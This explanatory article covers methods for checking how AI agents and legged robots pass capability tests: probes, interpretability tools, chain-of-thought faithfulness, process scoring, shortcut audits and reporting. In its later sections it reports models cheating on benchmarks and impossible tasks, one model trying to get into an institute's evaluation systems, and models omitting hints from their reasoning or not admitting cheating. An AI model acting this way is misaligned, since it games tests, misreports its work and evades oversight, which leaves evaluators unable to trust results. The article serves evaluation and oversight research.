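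Timing helps show where a robot got its information about the terrain. Wang and colleagues' controller adjusted its steps before contact, which requires advance information. SWAQ's estimate changed when the foot struck and took several contacts to settle. The estimate also stayed coarse, as the decoder tended to replace the sharp edges of stairs with a smooth slope. The memory therefore seems to contain something closer to the ground's overall direction and steepness than the layout of individual steps.

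Since the training had forced the memory to carry terrain information, finding some there is no surprise. Pan and colleagues wanted to know whether the information survived in the later layers, which turn the memory into actions. They tested this with *probes*, simple models trained to read a quantity out of a network's internal state. Their probes were linear, meaning that each one multiplied the activities of a layer's units by fixed weights and added up the results. They fitted the probes on some simulated environments and tested them on others, using

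$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value of the quantity, $\hat y_i$ is the probe's reading and $\bar y$ is the average true value. A probe scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average.

The table gives scores for the last layer before the action. The researchers trained separate probes to recover the real quantity and the decoder's estimate of it.

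| Quantity | $R^2$ for the real value | $R^2$ for the decoder's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ground heights | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Forward slope | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Speed of the body | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Previous action | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The terrain estimate, including its errors, is therefore still easy to read just before the network issues its joint commands. The scores for the real ground are lower, as expected for a robot that detects each step only after hitting it.

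### Information that a network holds but does not use

None of this shows that the terrain estimate affects how the robot walks. A probe's score depends on what the evaluator can extract from a layer, and the rest of the network may not use that information.

SWAQ's own dimensions show how easily this can happen. Its last hidden layer has 128 units, and the sizes of its inputs imply that it controls 13 joints. In a network of this standard design, the output layer multiplies the list of 128 activities, $h$, by a matrix $A$ with 13 rows to produce the joint commands. If the evaluator changes the activities by some amount $v$ for which $Av=0$, then

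$$A(h+v)=Ah+Av=Ah$$

and the commands stay exactly the same. Such changes make up at least 115 of the layer's 128 dimensions, because 13 outputs can respond to at most 13 independent directions. A probe could read the slope perfectly from the other 115.

A probe can also succeed because the quantity correlates with something else. On an upward slope, a robot's hips and knees bend differently and its body leans. A probe given only the joint angles and body tilt could estimate the slope fairly well, even if the network had never computed it. An evaluator can check for this by training the same probe on the sensor readings and seeing how much better it does on the network's internal state.

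Some indirect evidence suggests that SWAQ's terrain information is useful. When the researchers retrained the policy without the decoder's predictions, the robots earned less reward and only reached easier terrain. This shows that learning to predict terrain and body motion helped the policy learn, but perhaps only by improving its memory in general. The researchers also point out that the decoder's training did not directly adjust the later layers, so something else must have kept the information there. However, even layers with random weights pass on much of what they receive.

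A causal test would change the estimate and watch the feet. The evaluator would find the direction $v$ in the network's internal state that corresponds to a steeper slope, then add some of it while the robot walked on flat ground:

$$h'=h+\delta v$$

If the robot lifted its feet as it does on stairs, and lifted them higher as $\delta$ grew, the estimate would be affecting its steps. Subtracting the same direction on real stairs should make it trip. Changes of the same size in random directions should have much less effect, which would rule out the possibility that any disturbance makes the robot step high.

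Pan and colleagues did not run such a test, although a simulator would make it quick. But the robot's next contact with the ground would start to correct a false estimate in its memory, so the evaluator might have to repeat the change at every time step. A large change could also push the network into a state it never reaches in normal walking, where the evaluator would learn little from its behaviour.

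The effect might also be the opposite of what the evaluator expected, as it was for some of the attention patterns that Li and colleagues studied.

### Tools for reading language models

For large language models, the quantities of interest are harder to define than a slope, and an evaluator may not know in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary text. It consists of two language models. One receives a list of numbers recorded inside the model under study and writes a description. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers:

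$$h\ \longrightarrow\ \text{description}\ \longrightarrow\ \hat h$$

Training rewards the pair for making $\hat h$ close to $h$. A description that left out most of what the numbers encoded would make the reconstruction poor, so training favors informative descriptions from the writer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions that people can understand or that are faithful to the model, although they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In principle, two models trained together could come to use words in ways that a human reader would misinterpret. Even a perfectly accurate description would, like a probe, show only what information the model's activity contains, not whether the model used it.

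The researchers therefore checked their findings by other means, including different interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised it was being tested, although it had not written this. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so even an accurate trace from a test may not reflect what the model does in ordinary use.

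Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how neural networks work, which has proved difficult, and now gives priority to safety research that could be useful within about 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text have worked well enough for Anthropic to base some of its production monitoring on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The same judgement seems right for capability evaluation, where a reading from inside a model is a good reason to run another test but is not enough by itself to accept or reject a pass.

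### What models leave out of their reasoning

Most leading language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* is the most readable evidence of how a model reached its answer, and it often looks like a complete explanation. An evaluator who relies on it assumes that it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what actually led to the answer.

Researchers test this by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

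*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind described here. The test covered 12 reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights and 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 on a wide range of academic subjects and 198 on graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Some hints suggested an answer on somebody's authority, for example, while others hid it in metadata or a visual pattern. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of the runs with a hint.

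Young then calculated how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in those cases:

$$f=\frac{\text{changed answers where the model acknowledged the hint}}{\text{all answers that the hint changed}}$$

The share of hints that models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. The share also varied with the kind of hint, from only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency to 53.9% for those that invited the model to agree with someone.

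Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model relied on a hint, and an evaluator finds no mention of it. If the model acknowledges 39.7% of the hints it uses and never mentions one it doesn't use, its silence lowers the probability only to about 38%. If it acknowledges 89.9%, the probability falls to about 9%. Real models sometimes mention a hint and then reject it, which makes silence even weaker evidence.

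The percentages depend on how the researcher decides what counts as an acknowledgement. Young first searched for telltale phrases and then used a panel of three language models as judges. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invited agreement, the results of two of the methods matched barely more often than they would have by chance. A difference of a few points is therefore little reason to rank one model above another.

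An evaluator who reads only the final answers will miss most of the models' acknowledgements of the hint. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it when they answer. But the answers may omit acknowledgements simply because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

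Young's design follows a 2025 study by Chen and others, a different team from the one that tested robot arms. According to Young, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length does not indicate honesty. In a related experiment, a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A model that has learned a shortcut through training may therefore be especially unlikely to write about it, which is a concern for capability tests.

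Omissions can be selective. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An evaluator needs to know about the helpful hints to decide whether a pass was deserved.

A chain of thought can fail in another way even if it mentions everything relevant. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents a faithful answer as a path from the prompt $P$, through the chain of thought $C$, to the answer $A$:

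$$P\rightarrow C\rightarrow A$$

The text should determine the answer, and the model should need the text to reach it. A model might instead go straight from $P$ to $A$ and write a sensible justification that matches the answer but has no effect on it, just as a probe can detect a slope that the robot doesn't use.

An evaluator can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by cutting the text short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. Young describes how Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models and found that the dependence varied considerably from task to task. A model may need the text to work through a long calculation, but it doesn't need it to recall a fact it has already learned.

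That suggests when to trust written reasoning, but the conditions are changing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models rely less on the text, it will become a weaker guide to how they reached their answers.

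Young also cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that chains of thought can remain highly informative for monitoring even when they are not fully faithful. If a model writes that it found the answer in a leaked file, an evaluator has an excellent reason to check the file. But a chain of thought that mentions no such shortcut doesn't prove that the model didn't take one.

### Scoring what an agent did

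When an agent uses tools, an evaluator can often check its method without having to decide whether its stated reasoning is faithful. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) scores which documents an agent searched for, opened and cited, and whether it was entitled to use them. It ignores the agent's stated reasoning because that reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer. The software that runs the tools records the calls, so the record doesn't depend on the agent's account.

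Before scoring, a person reviews a list of requirements for each task: what the agent must check, which sources it may use and what dates apply. A program then compares the agent's tool calls with the list. The questions are of three kinds: whether something is missing, such as a report that nobody wrote; what a particular employee could have known on a given date; and whether one event caused another. For the first kind, the agent must look in the right places before it says that something is missing.

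In one example, the agent had to find out whether a page involving an employee called Jamie had appeared on a company's internal site on a certain day. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and answered that it did not exist. Flynt gave the question and the agent's answer to two other language models, which scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1. One of them praised the agent for checking all the site's activity that day, though the agent had not done so.

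GroundEval gave the answer itself 0 and the agent's search 0.273. It combines the two scores and lowers the result if the agent used forbidden sources:

$$S=(w_a S_{\text{answer}}+w_t S_{\text{search}})(1-v)^2$$

The weights $w_a$ and $w_t$ are 0.3 and 0.7 for questions about missing things. The violation rate $v$ was 0 here, so the total was $0.7\times0.273\approx0.191$.

The example warns against judging answers by how plausible they sound, but it is weaker evidence for inspecting the process. The two judges received neither the tool calls nor the correct answer. A reviewer with the full trace, like those CAISI uses, could have noticed the missing page, and checking the answer would also have caught the error. The agent also failed on the answer in both of Flynt's other worked examples, so none of the three shows a correct answer that rests on evidence the agent should not have used, which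 is what GroundEval is mainly meant to detect.

Flynt's answer scores provide little evidence that the agent could find and use the right documents, and the tool calls are much more informative. The agent attempted 96 questions with its tools and again with no access to any documents. Without documents, its average answer score was higher on questions about missing things (0.487, against 0.359 with them) and about causes (0.220 against 0.063), and almost the same on questions about what someone could have known.

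Flynt notes that a record of actions leaves out anything the agent received by another route, such as a document pasted into its instructions. If the evaluator can rule out such routes, a missing tool call is strong evidence that the agent did not use a given source, because an agent that never opened a page cannot have based its answer on it.

A tool call that did happen is weaker evidence, because an agent can open a document and ignore it. To test whether the agent relied on the page about Jamie, the evaluator could change the date on the page and run the agent again. If the agent opened the altered page and still gave the old answer, it probably hadn't relied on the page.

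## Matching the check to the claim

Reading traces, training blind baselines and altering inputs all take time, and many evaluations don't need them. The checks worth doing depend on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Claim | Check it needs | When an outcome score is enough |
|---|---|---|
| This product is correct | Check the product itself | When the check covers everything that matters about the product |
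| The system could cause this harm | Give it many attempts and a generous budget, then read the successes and near misses | When it succeeds by a route that also exists outside the test |
| It will work in these known conditions | Test it on a random sample of those conditions | When the sample is large and the success condition rules out the harms that matter |
| It will work in conditions nobody has tested | Find out which method it uses and what would make that method fail | Rarely, and then mostly for ranking similar systems |
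| It has this particular competence | Set tasks that other routes can't pass, then alter the inputs | When every plausible rival fails the task |
| It follows the rules that govern the work | Compare the trace with the rules | When breaking a rule always changes the result |

A correct product is correct no matter how the system produced it, so a mathematician can rely on a computer-checked proof without knowing how anyone found it. Most software tests give much weaker assurance, because they try only some of the inputs a program might receive.

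One break-in by a route that exists on real networks is enough to show that an agent has a dangerous capability. A long series of failures is less conclusive evidence that it doesn't, since the agent may have lacked time or a tool.

If the conditions a system will face are known, its success rate on a fair sample of them is a good forecast even when its method is unknown, because the sample already includes the difficulties it will usually meet. When nobody can sample the conditions, the forecast has to come from knowledge of how the system works, such as whether a robot arm replays a memorised movement.

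A pass is evidence of a competence only if systems without it would probably have failed. When rules govern how the agent does the task, as with the bank's notice to its customer, the agent can break a rule and still produce the right form.

### Qualifying a system for known conditions

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, set out a procedure for deciding whether a company can rely on an agent for a particular kind of work. The company defines success before the test. For clinical audits, success might mean a correct verdict with no disqualifying defect in the process, so the score also depends on whether the agent followed the rules of the work. The evaluators use one set of cases to choose a policy for sending some of the agent's answers to a human reviewer, then test that policy on new cases without changing it.

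The agent and its reviewers qualify only if the lower confidence bound on their joint success rate reaches the target. With a 90% target and a one-sided 95% bound, 96 successes in 100 independent cases are enough, but 95 are not. Anyone who changes the policy after seeing the results has to repeat the test on new cases.

Two models in the study had nearly the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%, presumably because the second model's stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. These review rates depend on an assumption about how often the human reviewers are right.

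### A benchmark for choosing footholds by sight

Suppose a laboratory wants a benchmark to show that a humanoid robot uses vision to choose its footholds. The claim has to be precise enough for a result to contradict it, such as "On dry, well-lit ground with gaps, this controller uses its camera to decide where each foot will land before the foot touches down." This claim doesn't cover how often the robot falls, which needs a separate test in the conditions where the robot will be used.

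The designers then list the other ways a robot might pass, and decide how to block or expose each one.

| Rival route | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Withstanding missteps | Leave a drop beside every foothold and record impact forces |
| Learning the spacing by touch and repeating it | Space the footholds irregularly |
| Memorising the course | Use a new layout for every trial |
| Feeling for the next foothold with a raised foot | Set a time limit and look for light contacts in the force record |
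| Using the camera only to detect rough ground, then stepping high | Shift the terrain map and see whether the footholds move |
| Following a visual marker, such as a painted edge | Move the marker without moving the foothold |

A path of flat-topped stones over a padded drop would meet most of these requirements. If the stones cover 40% of the area where each foot might land, a robot that ignores where they are will hit eight in a row only about 0.07% of the time ($0.4^8\approx0.0007$). The stones must still be large enough for a robot that sees well to cross, or we will learn little from failures.

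The designers should next train a blind controller as a baseline. It should start with the same skills as the sighted one and train on the same terrain for as long, so that differences in training don't distort the comparison. As a second baseline, they should run the sighted controller with a map of flat ground, then use whichever baseline crosses more often. If neither crosses in 100 trials each, a crossing by the sighted robot is strong evidence that it used information about the stones.

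Evaluators can test the claim most directly on a solid floor, by giving the controller a map of a stone path while the robot walks across flat ground. If the controller chooses its footholds from the map, the feet should come down where the stones would be. The floor feels just like the top of a stone, so touch doesn't contradict the map, and there are no gaps to fall into if the robot misses.

The evaluators then slide the map a few centimetres in random directions and fit

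$$\text{shift in foothold}=\beta\times\text{shift in map}+\text{error}$$

If $\beta$ is close to 1, the feet follow the map, and if it is close to 0, the map has no effect on where they land. The shifts must be small enough that the robot doesn't switch to a different stone. Wang and colleagues measured where the robot lifted its foot in their shifted-map test, but a claim about footholds requires measuring where the foot lands. If the controller works directly from camera images, evaluators must alter the images, which is easiest in a simulator.

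In all these trials, the evaluators record the position of every foothold and the force of every impact. They can calculate the safe foothold rate from the positions. For forces, *TACT-ful* (Ly, Dang et al., 2026) reports the 95th percentile, which reveals occasional hard landings that an average could hide. In its simulations, a standard policy with a depth camera succeeded on 52% of trials on ordinary terrain, and its 95th-percentile force was about 6.7 times half the robot's weight, the highest of the four policies compared. Heavy landings alone wouldn't refute the claim, since a robot can choose a foothold by sight and still land on it hard. But a robot that succeeds with both heavy landings and poor footholds is probably surviving its missteps.

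Before running anything, the designers write down what each result would mean. The thresholds here are only examples.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A blind baseline crosses more than 10 of 100 paths | The terrain is unsuitable, and crossings don't count as evidence |
| The sighted robot crosses fewer than 50 of 100 paths | The benchmark does not support the claim, but does not refute it either |
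| The 95% interval for $\beta$ lies entirely below 0.5 | The claim is false for this controller |
| The feet follow the painted marker when it moves away from the stone | The claim is false for this controller |
| The robot corrects its steps only after contact | The claim is false for this controller |

Without such a list, a laboratory that finds $\beta=0.2$ will be tempted to say that its robot "partly" uses vision. If the designers change the terrain or a threshold after seeing the results, they should test again on new layouts.

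Most of the trials can run in simulation, but some should run on hardware because the claim is about a real robot. Ly and colleagues acknowledge that all their measurements come from a simulator and that their hardware demonstrations don't establish a success rate. The solid-floor test suits a real humanoid particularly well because a wrong step does no damage.

### The same steps for a coding agent

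Suppose the claim is that an agent can find and repair faults in unfamiliar software. The agent might instead look up the repair online, read it in the project's history, remember it from training, or write code that produces only the outputs the tests check. NIST describes countermeasures for several of these shortcuts. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. Evaluators can also delete project histories and add hidden tests that check different values. To prevent the agent from relying on memory, they can plant new faults in private code.

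An impossible task can serve as the blind baseline, because no agent can pass it honestly. According to NIST, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in most cases.

Impossible tasks need to be run in a secure environment. The UK's AI Security Institute accidentally set a model one such task. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

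Evaluators can change the program so that the original repair no longer works. An agent that understands the fault can adapt, whereas one that remembers the repair will probably submit the old version. Evaluators can also block a suspected source of answers. Scale AI found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked the website that hosted many of the benchmarks they were attempting.

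The trace then shows which files the agent read and what it changed. The evaluators might decide beforehand to reject the claim if the agent's score on altered faults is less than half its score on the originals, or if more than 10% of its passes came from shortcuts.

### How many passes to audit

To estimate that last figure, evaluators can read a random sample of passes. If none of $n$ sampled passes shows a shortcut, the rule of three again gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the share of all passes that show one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for drug trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody had a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators require its use.

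Suppose an agent passes 600 of 1,000 tasks, and an auditor reads 100 of those passes without finding a shortcut. At most about 3% of the passes, or 18, relied on one, so the corrected score lies between 58.2% and 60%. If the auditor finds one shortcut, the bound rises to about 4.7%, or 28 passes.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out that other confidence levels may suit other decisions. After $n$ clean passes, the exact bound is $1-\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence and 0.01 for 99%. At 99%, 100 clean passes give a bound of about 4.5%.

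Small audits can easily miss a real problem. In the study by Stein, Brown and colleagues, 16 of 464 successful runs on security puzzles were undeserved. An auditor who read 30 randomly chosen runs from the 464 would have had about a one-in-three chance of finding none of the 16. Reading 100 would have reduced that chance to about 2%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. An auditor who recognises only 80% of shortcuts has to divide the bound by 0.8, so 100 clean passes give a bound of 3.75% instead of 3%.

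The passes also need to be independent. Chatrath and colleagues warn against treating repeated runs of one task as separate cases. If an auditor reads ten passes on each of ten tasks, and loopholes are specific to tasks, those hundred passes may provide little more information than one pass from each task.

The bound applies only to random samples. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, suggest also looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps, and at models that solve hard tasks but fail easier ones. Searches like these should turn up more shortcuts per hour of reading, but evaluators can't use the results to estimate a rate, so they have to report them separately.

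How careful the review must be also depends on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues point out that evaluators looking for a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a database, may need only a few confirmed cases, so they should set the reviewer to miss as little as possible. When evaluators want to estimate how common a behaviour is, false alarms and missed cases both distort the estimate.

### Correcting an automated reviewer's count

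An AI reviewer can read every pass, but its count needs correcting. *Sensitivity* is the share of real shortcuts that it flags, also called recall. *Specificity* is the share of honest passes that it leaves unflagged. If $\theta$ is the true share of passes that used a shortcut, then

$$\text{observed rate}=\text{sensitivity}\times\theta+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\theta)$$

The first term covers the shortcuts it catches and the second its false alarms. Solving for $\theta$ gives

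$$\theta=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive this formula for medical tests. Suppose an agent passes 1,000 of 2,000 tasks and the reviewer flags 120 of the passes, or 12%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the corrected rate is

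$$\theta=\frac{0.12+0.95-1}{0.90+0.95-1}=\frac{0.07}{0.85}\approx8.2\%$$

About 82 passes used a shortcut. The reviewer caught 74 of them and also flagged 46 honest passes.

The corrected rate is very sensitive to specificity. If specificity were 90% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would fall to 2.5%. At 85%, the formula gives a negative rate, which means the assumed error rates don't fit the observed count.

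Evaluators have to estimate both error rates from passes that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues give the standard error, which can be written as

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{\theta^2\,a(1-a)}{m}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2\,b(1-b)}{r}}$$

Here $p$ is the observed rate among $n$ passes, $a$ is the sensitivity measured on $m$ labelled shortcuts, and $b$ is the specificity measured on $r$ labelled honest passes. $J$ is $a+b-1$, the denominator of the correction. With 50 labelled shortcuts and 200 labelled honest passes, the standard error in the example is 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 12%.

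When shortcuts are rare, most of the uncertainty may come from having too few honest examples. In Edwards and colleagues' example, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 people without the virus.

Labelled shortcuts are also hard to collect. If people take them only from passes that the reviewer flagged, the reviewer will appear to catch everything. AISI tested its reviewer on cheating that people had identified by hand, and still describes its reported rates as lower bounds.

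The correction needs more than a single figure for agreement with people. *Reveree* (2026) tests agents on reverse-engineering challenges and uses an AI judge to decide which stages of understanding they reached. The judge agreed with a human expert on 53 of 60 decisions, or 88.3%. In six of the seven disagreements, the judge missed a stage that the expert had credited, so its errors were mostly of one kind. Four of the seven also came from a single run, so the 60 decisions again provide less evidence than 60 independent ones would.

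*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes correcting AI judges' scores in the same way, with confidence intervals that reflect both the test data and the labelled data. But an evaluator comparing two models can't safely assume the judge makes the same errors on both.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports $J$ for a judge that marked two models' answers to biology questions. It was 0.09 for one model, barely better than chance, and 0.38 for the other. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

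The same thing could happen with shortcuts. Suppose two agents each use shortcuts in 8% of passes, and the reviewer catches 90% of the first agent's but only 50% of the second's, with a specificity of 95% for both. An evaluator who applies the 90% figure to both will estimate 8% for the first and about 4% for the second, so the agent with the less obvious shortcuts will appear to use them half as often.

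### What to report

How evaluators treat disqualified passes can matter more than anything else about a result. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

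| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR published all the estimates and said that it considered none of them a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. A reader who saw only one estimate would not have known how much it depended on the rule.

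A report should therefore give the raw score, the score after excluding disqualified passes, and the audit method. For the agent that passed 1,000 of 2,000 tasks, it might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 50.0% |
| Estimated score with shortcuts as failures | 45.9%, with an interval of 43.8% to 47.9% for uncertainty about the shortcuts |
| Estimated score without the affected tasks | 47.9% |
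| Review | An AI reviewer read all 1,000 passes and flagged 120 |
| Reviewer's accuracy | Sensitivity 90% on 50 labelled shortcuts, specificity 95% on 200 labelled honest passes |
| Conditions | No internet access, project history removed, full instructions attached |

The correction estimates how many passes were undeserved but doesn't identify them. Before disqualifying a particular run, somebody has to read it.

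The conditions matter because evaluators may run the same benchmark differently without knowing it. CAISI had been giving agents internet access on a coding benchmark while others had not, and it discovered this only by reading the others' published traces. Published traces also let outsiders recheck a leaderboard after someone discovered that agents could read fixes in the project history. When evaluators can't publish everything, NIST suggests releasing a representative subset, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest redacting traces or giving independent evaluators controlled access.

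Process measures also need exact definitions, because two laboratories that define a stumble differently could report very different stumble rates for the same walk. Ly and colleagues count a stumble only when the foot is moving and the horizontal force on it is more than four times the vertical force, a much stricter rule than Sun and colleagues use.

Readers should also know who could influence the report. METR disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the post. It said it had not changed any conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review.

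### Deciding how much checking to pay for

If a person needs 15 minutes to read a trace, reading all 1,000 passes in the example takes 250 hours. Reading the 120 that the AI reviewer flagged takes 30 hours, but labelling 250 passes to measure its accuracy adds more than 60. A random audit of 100 passes takes 25 hours and needs no correction for an AI reviewer's errors. The AI reviewer is a better choice if the evaluator will use it many times or needs to find individual cases.

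Asking the agent whether it cheated is unreliable, though it would take even less effort. AISI found that models did not consistently admit cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. It warns that this review delays results, and that faster model releases may leave outside evaluators too little time to do it.

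Evaluators can stop checking when no plausible finding would change the decision. If a buyer requires a score of 55%, and an audit has shown that an agent's corrected score is at least 58.2%, the buyer doesn't need a more exact shortcut rate. A buyer who also cares about harm or broken rules would still need to check for those.

### When developers train for the measure

Once a process measure is public, developers can train systems to do well on it. Ly and colleagues rewarded their controller for placing the robot's feet close to targets, which a planner chose partly for flatness and height. Without the planner's terrain terms, the distance between feet and targets rose from 8.8 to 25.1 cm. Using this distance to compare this robot with another laboratory's would partly measure which one had been trained to reduce it. The robot's impact forces are better evidence because none of the listed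 rewards is for soft landings.

Training for a measure can still produce real improvement. Ly and colleagues' robot succeeded on 70% of simulated trials on ordinary terrain with the terrain terms, and the same design succeeded on 53% without them. But a system may also raise its score without improving at what the score is meant to measure. Ly and colleagues point out that some earlier foothold rewards check whether there is ground beneath the sole but don't penalise landing on the edge of a stair. A robot trained with such a reward could score very well and still land on edges.

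Evaluators should prefer measures that are hard to improve without the competence being tested. For example, if a robot learns to step wherever a shifted map shows a stone, it has learned to choose footholds from the map, so training for that test does little harm to the benchmark.

Written reasoning is much easier to spoil. METR was reassured that OpenAI had not trained against GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, since such training could lead a model to hide its intentions. METR added that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Using a trace reviewer's verdicts as a training reward would carry the same risk. The agent might stop using shortcuts, or it might learn ones the reviewer doesn't recognise.

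Developers can help by disclosing which process measures they trained on. Evaluators can also keep a related measure private. If a new robot's published foothold score rises sharply while its impact forces stay the same, evaluators have good reason to check where its feet are landing.
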